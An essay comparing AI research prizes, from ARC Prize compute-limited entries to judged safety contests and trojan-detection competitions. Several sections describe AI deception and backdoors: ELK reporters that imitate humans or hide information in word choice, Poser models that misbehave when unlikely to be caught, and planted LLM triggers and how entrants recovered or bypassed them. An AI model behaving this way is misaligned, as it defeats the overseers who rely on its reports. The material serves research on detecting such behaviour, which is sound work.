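### 2024 and 2025: training on each puzzle

The 2024 ARC Prize used the first puzzle set, ARC-AGI-1. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but was ineligible for a prize because it declined to publish its code. The ARChitects won the $25,000 first prize with 53.5%.

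The ARChitects relied on test-time training, which means training a model further on the puzzle it has to solve. They started with a language model they had already trained to write grids as text. For each new puzzle, their program made extra examples from the demonstration pairs, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, and briefly trained the model on them. It then generated several candidate answers and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one when the puzzle was rotated or reflected in different ways.

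Test-time training suits the contest's limits well. The GPUs cannot hold a very large model, but the time limit allows several minutes per puzzle. That is more than a small model needs just to answer, so it can use the spare time to train on the puzzle and improve its accuracy.

For 2025 the organisers switched to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, and scores fell. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. NVARC won with 24.03%, at a computing cost of $0.20 a puzzle. It had built on the ARChitects' published 2024 entry and added many synthetic puzzles for training. The ARChitects had switched to a different kind of model and came second with 16.53%.

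Within a year, a rival had used the ARChitects' published work to beat them. That is good for the sponsor, but it gives entrants a reason to hesitate before publishing. An open-source condition works only if a team values the prize more than keeping its methods secret, and $25,000 was evidently not enough for MindsAI in 2024. MindsAI did win the third-place prize in 2025.

### 2026: fitting a large model into four small GPUs

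The foundation that runs the prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Four teams passed 85%.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments help explain how scores could rise so far on the same puzzle set. They ran three models within the contest's limits and recorded the scores on the public leaderboard's hidden puzzles:

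| Model | First score | Best or final score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 2025 model, 4 billion parameters | 28.96 | 33.06 | More training on real puzzles, better scheduling |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion parameters | 26.81 | 44.03 | Mostly the way the program ran the model |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, larger still | Not given | 56.67 | Pruning, more working memory, checking of programs |

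Both Qwen models are general reasoning models with downloadable weights. They write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so a compute limit mainly restricts how much text they can write. Nguyen and Trinh calculated that the 27-billion-parameter model could write about 21 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in twelve hours, or 62,000 for each grid it had to produce. That was enough for one long attempt at each grid, but not two.

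Their program therefore started a long first attempt at every grid before starting any second attempts, and cut off reasoning that ran past a fixed length. After each answer, the model wrote a short Python program to carry out the puzzle's rule. If that program reproduced all the demonstration pairs, its output was used as a second answer, which was very often right.

The foundation had measured the original 27-billion-parameter model at about 42% without the twelve-hour limit, at a cost of $0.45 a puzzle. Under the limit, Nguyen and Trinh began at 26.81 and ended at 44.03. Most of their work on this model went into recovering the score lost to the time limit.

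*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes another entry that divided the time between two methods. A language model writes candidate solutions for at most 60% of the twelve hours, and an evolutionary search spends the rest changing and recombining them.

Memory was the main obstacle for the largest model, which has well over 100 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, even 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB, about twice what the four GPUs hold together. Entrants could shrink the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantization) or by removing parts of the network (pruning). Each layer of this model has 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Nguyen and Trinh cut the 512 to 384 and then to 296. This pruning, together with a more compact way of storing the model's working memory, let the program keep 3.6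 times as much text in memory and so work on more puzzles at once.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) started from the same model and, with the same GPUs and time limit, reached 87.22 on the public leaderboard, over 30 points higher. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder pruned the experts, stored them at three bits per parameter, and then trained the compressed model to recover lost accuracy. A smaller model predicted the next tokens so that the large one only had to check them. Frieder found that none of these choices alone explained the result.

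Entrants making dozens of small changes will sometimes mistake luck for progress. Better scheduling seemed to raise the average score of NVARC's old model from 31.72 to 33.06, but that gain of 1.34 is less than the typical difference between two runs of the same program.

### What more computing bought

In 2024 the organisers also kept a leaderboard for programs with internet access and up to $10,000 of computing, roughly a thousand times what a Kaggle entry could use. Its best score when the contest ended was 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects' 53.5%. On that evidence, Kaggle's limits lowered entrants' scores very little.

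This changed within weeks, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Higher spending also went with higher scores on the second puzzle set. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle in late 2025. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% at $31 a puzzle, using software that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. NVARC scored 24% at less than a hundredth of Poetiq's cost. By the end of December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq had reached 75% for under $8 a puzzle with a newer OpenAI model, though on the public puzzles.

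A year later the best offline entry had overtaken all of these. Most of that improvement came from the underlying models, which were developed outside the contest and would have improved anyway. The untuned 27-billion-parameter model already beat NVARC's specialised winner by 18 points at about twice the cost. The limits gave entrants a reason to make such models run on cheap hardware, in a form that anyone can download and check.

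### Setting and paying for a target

A threshold prize protects the sponsor from paying a large sum for a small improvement. But entrants who fall short get nothing, and in a hard contest everyone may fall short. Netflix addressed this with progress prizes. The ARC Prize pays the top-ranked teams each year whether or not they reach 85%, with $275,000 divided among eight places in 2026. For ARC-AGI-3, its newer and harder puzzle set, it also added two milestone prizes, awarded partway through the contest to the best open-source entries.

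These early payments keep people interested. Both sponsors also made publication a condition of receiving them, so every entrant could start the next round from the best methods of the last. NVARC built on the ARChitects' work one contest later, and in 2026 Nguyen and Trinh built on NVARC's, as did Case and Danger.

Sponsors also have to decide what happens once a team reaches the target. Netflix gave the other teams 30 more days, which produced a second entry just as good as the first. ARC Prize's rules promised a $150,000 bonus to the "first eligible solution" to reach 85%, but according to Faisal the four teams that did so shared it. Sharing is probably fairer when nobody learns the private scores until the end, because the order of submission then has little bearing on who deserves the money.

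An entry can pass the ARC Prize's 85% threshold by luck because the private test set has only 120 puzzles. A program that would solve 82% of all such puzzles has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 85% on a set that size. Chen's 91.25% is too far above the threshold for luck to matter much, but a team that scored 86% might not pass again on a new set.

### Whether the methods were useful elsewhere

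In both contests, a target that looked reachable held people's attention for years, and the entries that reached it combined many parts. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in 2026, over six times as many entries as the year before. Some of this growth had other causes, since the 2026 count covers two contests instead of one and language models had made entering much easier.

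Netflix had a practical problem and used its own data as the test, so a method that did well in the contest was likely to be of some use to the company. The ARC Prize's organisers, by contrast, wanted new ideas about how a machine can learn something unfamiliar from a few examples. They used grid puzzles as a stand-in for that kind of learning and have no use for the solved puzzles themselves.

By that standard the record is mixed. Test-time training was a real idea and won twice, but general reasoning models that nobody had designed for the contest soon overtook it on this test. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues already thought that engineering was the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, while matching human efficiency still needed new ideas. Frieder's account fits their forecast about accuracy. The foundation is now preparing a fourth puzzle set for 2027, which Faisal says will test whether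 a system can invent new ideas.

The ARC Prize's compute limits prevented the difficulty Netflix had with its winning blend. Each entry must run entirely on four small GPUs, so the sponsor receives a working program with known compute requirements. Methods for fitting a large model onto such hardware are also useful to many people outside the competition.

The compressed models may be less useful. Nguyen and Trinh chose which experts to keep by how often the model used them on ARC puzzles, and the resulting list differed substantially from the one based on ordinary programming work. A model pruned for the contest has probably lost some of what it needs for other tasks, and the contest's score does not measure that loss.

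## Prizes awarded by judges, and what they lead entrants to publish

The Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize could pay for accuracy because a program could measure it. Much of what AI safety researchers want has no such measure. No program can check whether an argument about deceptive AI is sound or whether a new safety test is worth running, so some sponsors ask people to decide. Judges can reward a promising idea that doesn't work well yet and pass over a high-scoring entry that teaches them nothing.

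Four recent contests of this kind drew quite different work:

| Contest | What entrants sent | Entries | Paid awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-knowledge prize, 2022 | Written proposals | 197 | 56 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | Sets of test questions | Just under 100 | 11 | $55,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Benchmarks | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |
| ARC Prize paper awards, 2025 | Papers about a working entry | 90 | 8 | $87,500 |

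### Proposals that had to survive counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center ran its prize on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, four years before the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture, the system may have inferred the theft to predict that picture, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The owners want to train a "reporter", an add-on that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check its answers only in situations they understand themselves. In those situations, a reporter that gives the system's own conclusions produces the same answers as one that predicts what a human would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when the human is fooled, which is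 when the answer matters most.

The Alignment Research Center judged ELK proposals by looking for counterexamples, which were coherent stories about the AI and the world in which the proposed training would still produce the reporter that imitates humans. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples and promised $5,000 for any proposal that survived them all. A proposal could earn $50,000 if the organisers hadn't considered it before and it either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea.

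Some entrants noticed that an imitating reporter gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been fooled, because the video is the same in both cases. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could pass that test by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video. The organisers had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each.

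Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could get around this by hiding information in its choice of words. The organisers thought this trick was nearly always available, so proposals that were vulnerable to it also got honourable mentions. Some entrants blocked the trick by limiting how answers could be phrased and requiring them to be consistent. To defeat those versions, the organisers had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide information in details nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded those proposals full prizes.

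The Alignment Research Center based its awards on how pessimistic the judges had to be to defeat an idea. That is a sensible test for work meant to hold up in the worst case, but the contest produced no solution. The center gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers. Most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the organisers admitted they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

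That is a modest return in new ideas for $274,000. But the organisers had said in advance that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that they would pay for ideas they already knew. Entrants could email an outline and hear whether it was likely to qualify, so the contest also taught them how the organisation thinks.

The contest also became harder, because later proposals had to survive any new counterexample that the organisers posted in the comments. In the first round, judges assessed 30 proposals and eight people shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. If each of the eight won with one proposal, about 27% of first-round proposals earned a prize, compared with 14% of later ones. The rate may instead have fallen because the best-prepared people entered early.

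Judges can also divide credit in ways that a ranking can't. One person who won a prize for earlier work estimated that they would have been half as likely to have the idea if they hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving him a quarter of the prize money. They believed the organisers did so.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers wanted such tasks because they might reveal flaws that would grow as companies built bigger systems. They ran each entry on several families of models, including some that entrants could not test themselves. A panel then judged how strong and how general the decline in performance was, how much it would matter in practice and how surprising it was.

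One winning task asked models to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending. In one example, the model had to write a sentence that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder" instead, presumably because they had memorised the saying better.

The organisers had planned a first prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. They gave eleven third prizes and no first or second prizes. They had reserved the larger awards for tasks with a strong decline across nearly all models and clear real-world consequences, and decided that no entry met that standard.

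Later results suggest they were right to be cautious. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest's evaluation. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four of them, while on six it fell at first and then rose in the largest models. OpenAI's GPT-4 also reversed the trend on a task about judging a bet by its odds instead of its outcome.

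A formula that paid for the steepest decline would have awarded all the prize money to trends that mostly didn't last. The judges couldn't test future models either, but they could decide that the evidence wasn't worth $100,000.

### New benchmarks for safety

For its SafeBench contest, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked for more fully developed entries. It wanted new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems and tracking progress. The center's *Winners* page gives three of the judges' criteria: how clearly a benchmark assesses safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements are to evaluate. Four judges awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000.

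The first prizes went to large, practical test sets. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking exercises. AgentDojo tests whether AI agents can complete their tasks while reading data that contains hidden hostile instructions. BackdoorLLM covers eight ways of planting secret behaviour in a language model. In these awards, the judges emphasised use on the most advanced models, relevance to present problems and broad coverage.

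The organisers singled out two of the second-prize winners as unusually original. One, Poser, consists of 324 pairs of language models. One model in each pair always behaves well, while the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught, and a detection method must distinguish them using only their internals. This resembles the problem that worries the Alignment Research Center, although the models are artificial. The judges emphasised broad coverage and use with current models, which probably made it hard for a test like this to win a first prize.

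Cybench fits awkwardly with the second criterion, because a model that improves on it has become better at hacking. It is useful as a warning, and government institutes in the US and UK, as well as Anthropic, have used it to assess new models. Judges can take that use into account, whereas a fixed rule about beneficial progress might have excluded Cybench.

The prize money probably didn't cause much of this work. Cybench has 27 authors, so an equal split of its award would come to about $1,850 each, far less than the work must have cost. But BioLP-bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, had a single author, to whom $20,000 may have mattered a great deal. All eight winners made their papers, code and data public, which academic researchers usually have reason to do anyway.

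### A small network that beat higher scorers

The ARC Prize judges papers as well as ranking scores. In 2025 it initially set aside $75,000 for papers, compared with $50,000 for the top scores. Chollet and colleagues had judges give each paper up to five points on each of six criteria:

- accuracy on the leaderboard
- how well the approach works beyond the contest
- how much it helps anyone reach 85%
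- how well the paper explains why the method works
- how completely it covers the entry
- novelty

Accuracy was worth 5 points out of 30. A method three points behind on accuracy could catch up by scoring one point higher on each of three other criteria. But every paper had to describe a working entry, so a paper that offered only an idea could not win.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize with the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters. The network starts with a rough answer and revises it up to 16 times, updating a set of intermediate numbers several times before each revision. It solved about 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVARC, whose 2025 model had 4 billion parameters, solved 24.03% and received $25,000 for the top score.

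The third-placed paper described an even smaller network, with 76,000 parameters, that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solved about 4% of the puzzles, fewer than the team that came fifth in the score ranking. None of the three highest-scoring teams won any of the eight paid paper awards, although one of them, NVARC, received an honourable mention for its paper.

The paper judges and the ranking differed less than this suggests, because Jolicoeur-Martineau's idea also helped another team win the score prize in the same contest. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC's winning entry as an ensemble that included components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. A ranking alone would have rewarded only the team that assembled the ensemble.

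Chollet and colleagues report that the number of papers rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, while the number of score entries stayed about the same. They added five awards of $2,500 because the papers were so good.

### The judged prize in the White-Box Estimation Challenge

The White-Box Estimation Challenge let judges award a smaller share of the prize money. The prize for the best algorithmic contribution was $10,000 of the $50,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 of the $100,000 in Phase 2. The original plan for Phase 2 was to award $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 for the three best scores.

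An early version of AIcrowd's challenge page also mentioned a prize for the clearest write-up of any entry above a certain score. Clear prose would have been a poor target, since language models produce it easily. Under the later guidelines, the Alignment Research Center would instead choose the method that most improved its understanding of the problem, and would probably favour the entry whose new mechanistic ideas most improved performance over known methods. It was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody could understand.

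The judges still used the score to decide what to read. They planned to start with the write-ups of the best-scoring entries, and AIcrowd said at the July town hall that the judges would review roughly the top ten, possibly more. In Phase 1, this could have excluded the work they most wanted to see. Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator, for example, scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, which was worse than the 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ that ranked 40th on the final public leaderboard.

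The guidelines are also unclear about which known methods an entry would be compared with. Team Puffi's estimator was much better than earlier calculations but no better than quasi-Monte Carlo. The organisers' stated preference for mechanistic ideas suggests that they would compare it with the earlier calculations, but an entrant choosing what to work on in July could not be sure.

AIcrowd had not yet decided the Phase 1 judged prizes when Phase 2 opened, and a limited search found no list of winners for either phase. The write-ups do show what sort of entry could compete for these prizes. In Phase 1, the strongest mechanistic candidates ranked far down, while the entrant at the top of the final public leaderboard had published no method, though that entrant could have sent the judges a write-up privately.

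In Phase 2, mechanistic methods reached the top of the ranking, so the same entry could win both kinds of prize. 504aldo's cumulant-propagation entry, around tenth place on 10 September, fits the guidelines well. Its write-up explains which ideas improved accuracy and which only saved compute. It also lists every fitted constant, which 504aldo had reason to do because the judges disliked tuning. Scaling the entry's table of 16 constants up or down by 10% changed the error by at most 2.3%, so the result doesn't depend on tuning them precisely.

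The organisers also offered community awards, typically $500 to $5,000, for public write-ups, feedback and reports of faults. These could reward useful work other than estimators. For example, trim_qewas's experiments with true values showed which quantities were not worth calculating more accurately. jamesrahenry counts 396 recorded findings from this work, of which 113 correct earlier conclusions and 51 refute trim_qewas's own ideas. Results like these can save other researchers months of work, but they don't improve trim_qewas's rank.

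### Secrecy while the leaderboard is open

The census author, jamesrahenry, concluded that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". An entrant in the lead has good reason to keep a method private, because anyone who copies it could win the money. amalgonim scanned Phase 1 submissions and found that nearly all of the 864 that beat amalgonim's own were undocumented.

The scan is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts submissions rather than teams. A team could make 50 submissions a day, so the 864 may come from far fewer teams. Many were probably small variations that nobody would bother to write up. But some of the secrecy was deliberate, since jamesrahenry left a sampling method out of their write-up while the competition was running.

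The timing of the write-ups also fits jamesrahenry's conclusion. Phase 1 closed on 10 August, and by 13 August the forum had seven PDF write-ups. Another fourteen write-up topics appeared between 14 and 18 August, around the deadline for the judged prize. By then, explaining a method could no longer help a Phase 1 rival. People often finish work at the last minute, so strategy may explain only part of the delay.

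Because teams kept their work secret, several separately built the same grid of input directions. Several entrants reported that correcting an estimate for lopsided distributions made it worse, but some of them had used the wrong sign in one term of a standard formula. With the right sign and the true statistics, the correction reduced the error about tenfold. amalgonim could find this mistake only because others had published their failures.

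When teams did publish, others built on their work. For example, pranay212 built on Team SOX's method of skipping neurons. Three teams tested their ideas on data that Keenan Pepper released mid-competition, which jamesrahenry considered the contribution others relied on most in that phase.

504aldo went further and published everything in September, more than a month before Phase 2 closed. The release included the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, a breakdown of where the entry used its compute, and 25 ideas that had failed. 504aldo's stated reason was "We are not going to catch the top of the board". Score prizes were planned for only three places, so tenth place would win nothing, while a public write-up could earn a community award and perhaps the judged prize. marius_binner, who was leading, would have risked a possible $50,000 by doing the same.

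The release quickly changed the leaderboard. On 10 September, 504aldo's score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ ranked tenth out of 139. When another entrant later improved the published code by changing one constant, a score of 5.23 × 10⁻⁹ ranked only about 80th. Some of those ahead may have found their own methods, but the leaderboard had 13 exact copies, so many had probably started from 504aldo's code. 504aldo said this was the purpose of releasing it.

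The sponsor learns nothing from copies, which also make the ranking a poor guide to who understands the problem. Improvements are more useful than copies if people explain them. 504aldo could see from the leaderboard that someone had cut the method's compute by between 7% and 22% without losing accuracy, but could only guess how. The entrant who had changed the constant then explained that change in the thread.

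Publishing the entry also let another team check 504aldo's claim that its rule linking fourth-order statistics to covariances fits better in deeper layers. The team tested the rule in its own estimator and, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, found 0.998 at the first layer but only 0.045 at the fifteenth. The two teams had measured different quantities, so the results did not conflict. But 504aldo had also confused measurements from before and after the ReLU, and corrected the documentation with credit to the reviewer.

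Sponsors can require openness at the end of a contest. To receive a prize in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a team must release its code under an open-source licence, or the money goes to the next eligible team. The rule doesn't expose winners to copying while the contest is running, but it also doesn't apply to the hundreds of entries that win nothing.

### Inconsistent judges, limited time and AI-written entries

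Judges make mistakes that a program would not. The organisers of the latent-knowledge prize admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They also said they did not plan to correct their errors because they lacked the time. In the discussion of the results, one entrant argued that the published counterexample did not apply to their proposal. An organiser replied that the judges had put the proposal in a different category, but later admitted misremembering, and perhaps misunderstanding, it.

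The organisers warned people not to read much into a rejection, which was honest but did little to help newcomers learn whether their ideas were any good. The published list of counterexamples helped more, because entrants could check their own work against it and dispute the result. The ARC Prize's six criteria make judging more uniform, but entrants can't check their scores because its organisers don't share them.

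Judging also takes up the time of the people who know the subject best. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, has a record of an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. According to the record, the two bottlenecks were the organisers' time and the prize's lack of prestige. Reading only the best-scoring entries, as the White-Box Estimation Challenge planned to do, saves judges time, but it means the formula determines which entries they read.

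Language models give judges more to read. An entrant can ask a model to improve an estimator and explain the result, then submit a fluent explanation without knowing whether it is true. The rules of the White-Box Estimation Challenge don't require entrants to understand their code. One participant wrote that AI tools had done most of the work on their entry, and that a table in their write-up was probably inaccurate because they had skipped their usual check by a second model.

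The organisers encouraged this use of AI but required entrants to disclose it. Under the Alignment Research Center's guidelines, entrants who are unsure why their code works must label the explanation as guesswork or say how they checked it. Judges may stop reading an entry if they notice dubious claims stated with confidence, so entrants take a risk by submitting a model's explanation unchecked. But the judges have to notice the error, which is hardest when the explanation is well written and the program works.

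504aldo's write-up is a good example of disclosure. It states that Claude wrote all the code, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and read the results. 504aldo gives the measurement behind each factual claim and labels unchecked interpretations "LLM explanation, not validated". The explanation of why the fourth-order statistics follow the covariances so closely has this label. Removing that part of the estimator roughly doubles the error, so judges can be confident that it works, but nobody has yet confirmed why.

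## Whether winning methods carry over to alignment

A method can win a contest fairly, with an honest write-up, and still not help with the problem the contest stands for. Winning methods can carry over to new problems to different degrees. At the least, a winning method should work on fresh test cases of the same kind, such as new random networks with the same width and depth. It may also work on a changed version of the task, such as networks of a different shape. A safety sponsor hopes it will work on the safety problem itself, for instance by predicting how often a trained AI system would do something catastrophic.

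Most contest evidence shows how methods perform on new cases, because that is what a private re-evaluation tests. The White-Box Estimation Challenge also changed the task by moving to wider, shallower networks, and the sampling-related methods that led Phase 1 apparently lost their lead. Hardly any contest tests methods on the safety problem itself, because a sponsor who could already score entries on that problem would not need a substitute task.

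### Looking for planted backdoors

Backdoor detection contests resemble the alignment problem more closely than most contests do. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier might work normally but read any sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. An AI system that behaves well until it detects a chance to misbehave would be similar, except that nobody would have planted the behaviour or know the trigger. Contest organisers can score the answers because they plant the backdoors themselves.

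| Contest | What entrants received | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022, main track | 1,000 image classifiers, labelled clean or backdoored | A suspicion score for each of a new set of classifiers |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | A language model with 1,000 triggers, the model it was made from, every harmful output and a fifth of the triggers | The other 800 triggers |
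| SaTML 2024 | Five language models made from one base, each with its own trigger | For each model, a short string that makes its answers as harmful as possible |

The 2022 competition scored entrants on the chance that their detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of three established detectors scored 73.7% and the winning team scored 99.98%.

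The winners computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained a small model on them to tell the two groups apart. This works without knowing what the trigger is or does. In a separate track, entrants had to locate the trigger, a small patch in the image. The best entry's predicted patches had an average overlap of only 28.4% with the real ones, where 100% is a perfect match.

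*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that treats a network's weights as a long list of numbers, picks the 1,000 that best separate clean from backdoored networks, and fits a weighted sum of them. It did well on many of the test sets from the 2022 challenge and from TrojAI, a long-running US government programme that runs similar contests.

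The detector depends on how the organisers made the networks. In most TrojAI rounds, the organisers fine-tuned all networks of the same design from a single public model, so Huster and colleagues could subtract that model and examine only the changes. The 2022 networks had no common starting point, and their neurons were in arbitrary order. On networks like these, the detector could struggle to beat random guessing until Huster and colleagues sorted each layer's weights by size.

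Huster and colleagues also couldn't fully explain what weight-based trojan detectors pick up. In one TrojAI round, a simple cut-off on the overall size of a model's weights could not separate trojaned models from clean ones. A more flexible classifier given the size of each layer's weights was right 64% of the time, and they had no strong explanation for why.

Someone who downloads a single model from the internet doesn't have dozens of labelled examples from the same attacker. They could plant their own backdoors and train a detector on those, but the attacker may have used another method. The 2022 contest partly tested this. In one track, teams had to make backdoors that were hard to detect, and the organisers used one of the best methods to build 1,000 networks for a final round. The three established detectors scored between 49% and 60.3% on them, and two teams scored 100%.

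Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a new detector may still catch a backdoor that evades existing ones. That is encouraging for defenders, but it does not show that a finished detector keeps working when attackers change their methods. Most winning teams also used different approaches for different types of network, and Mazeika and colleagues left open whether a single method could do as well.

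The metric in the track for hard-to-detect backdoors was flawed because teams did better the lower the detectors scored, even below 50%. A detector that scores 30% is still useful, since reversing its answers gives a score of 70%. Even allowing for this, the winning backdoors were harder to detect than the organisers' own.

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), TrojAI's evaluators ran further experiments on the detectors from its leaderboard. They examined how overfitted the detectors were, how sensitive they were to the type of model and to small changes in its weights, and how well they worked on natural trojans, which are triggers that arise without anyone planting them. Few sponsors run such follow-up experiments, although they already have the entries.

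### When forcing an output counts as finding a trigger

For 2023 the organisers moved to language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes the aim as improving methods for detecting hidden functionality. The organisers planted 100 harmful outputs, such as damaging computer commands, and gave each one ten triggers that looked like ordinary text.

The score was the average of two measures. Recall measured how closely an entrant's guesses matched the wording of the real triggers, and attack success measured how reliably those guesses produced the harmful outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top methods had a recall of around 0.16, about the same as sentences picked at random from similar text. High attack success was much easier to achieve. One participant's best run, reported in *Evaluating and Improving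 the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), had an attack success of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167, while random text had a recall of 0.14.

Those two figures average 0.58. Random text would score about 0.07 if it never produced the outputs, so nearly all of the apparent progress came from forcing a known output by means other than its trigger. Entrants got better at that, which is useful for testing a model before release, but they did not find the triggers.

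*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is by the team that came first on the smaller of the two models. When the team started its search at a real trigger in that model, the search stayed there only about a third of the time. Otherwise it moved to a different string that produced the output more reliably. A better search would therefore not have helped much, because the real triggers were often not the strings that best met the search's objective.

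They also say that a real investigator would lack the exact harmful outputs, some of the triggers, and the original model. They think detecting whether a model has been tampered with is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the 2023 contest did not test that. Harder questions may also attract less effort in contests. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) notes that one of the more complex tasks in the 2022 contest drew 5 teams, while detection drew 18.

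The contest at the 2024 SaTML conference used a different kind of backdoor. Each of its five models normally refused harmful requests but complied with any request that ended in a secret string. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) covers the 12 valid entries. A separate model rated how safe the answers were, and each entrant's score was the sum of the average ratings for the five models, with lower scores being better. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The top three entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

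The two best teams both compared the five models with each other. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or piece of a word it can read. The organisers had trained all five models from the same base, so the embeddings started identical. The pieces in a model's trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, and their embeddings had moved further than the others. For four of the five models, the winning team used this to reduce about 32,000 candidates to between 33 and 62. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

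Rando and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would have several such models in practice, and ask future researchers to find methods that don't need them. The organisers also planted the triggers in 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, whereas a careful attacker might use far less. The third-placed team did not rely on comparing embeddings, so its score of −20.4 may better indicate what an investigator with one suspicious model could do.

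### From random networks to trained ones

The White-Box Estimation Challenge has a longer distance to cover, because its test networks have not learned anything. The Alignment Research Center is betting that researchers can extend methods for random networks to trained ones. The argument needs at least these steps:

1. A mechanistic method matches or beats sampling on random networks.
2. For a trained network, there is a reasonably short explanation, or "advice", that tells the method which features of the weights matter.
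3. A program can build that advice during training, updating it at each step, without using much more compute than the training itself.
4. This still works when the training data come from the real world and no formula describes the inputs.
5. The resulting estimates are good enough to predict rare, dangerous behaviour and train against it.

The first step is partly complete, for wide networks that are not too deep. Wu and colleagues prove that their estimates are accurate on average over random weights as the width grows. Their proof does not guarantee accuracy for any particular set of weights, including the set that training produces.

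A method that tracks only means and covariances can misestimate a neuron's average output in a trained network. Suppose the network contains three signals, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and training has made the third equal to the product of the first two. A later neuron adds them up, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 when all three signals are +1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.25. Any two of the signals are independent, so their covariance is zero, and the method estimates the average as 0.107.

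Third-order cumulants would reveal the connection here. But if there were ten signals and the tenth was the product of the other nine, the cumulants up to the ninth order would be the same as for ten unrelated signals, and a full tenth-order table for 256 neurons would have about 10²⁴ entries. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such an arrangement, but training may do so if the arrangement improves the network's performance. The advice would be which of those entries to track.

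The Alignment Research Center accepts this criticism of its present methods. It says that they start from normal distributions and track the simplest departures from them, but that specific higher-order departures can matter much more in a trained network. The disagreement is about whether anyone can find the right departures with little computation. The organisation hopes that a program can record structure as it forms during training, so that it never has to search the finished network for it.

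There is little evidence on trained networks. *Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's work on networks with a very wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained. The center had worked out what the advice should contain and believed a program could learn it during training, but had not finished the calculation that turns the advice into an estimate.

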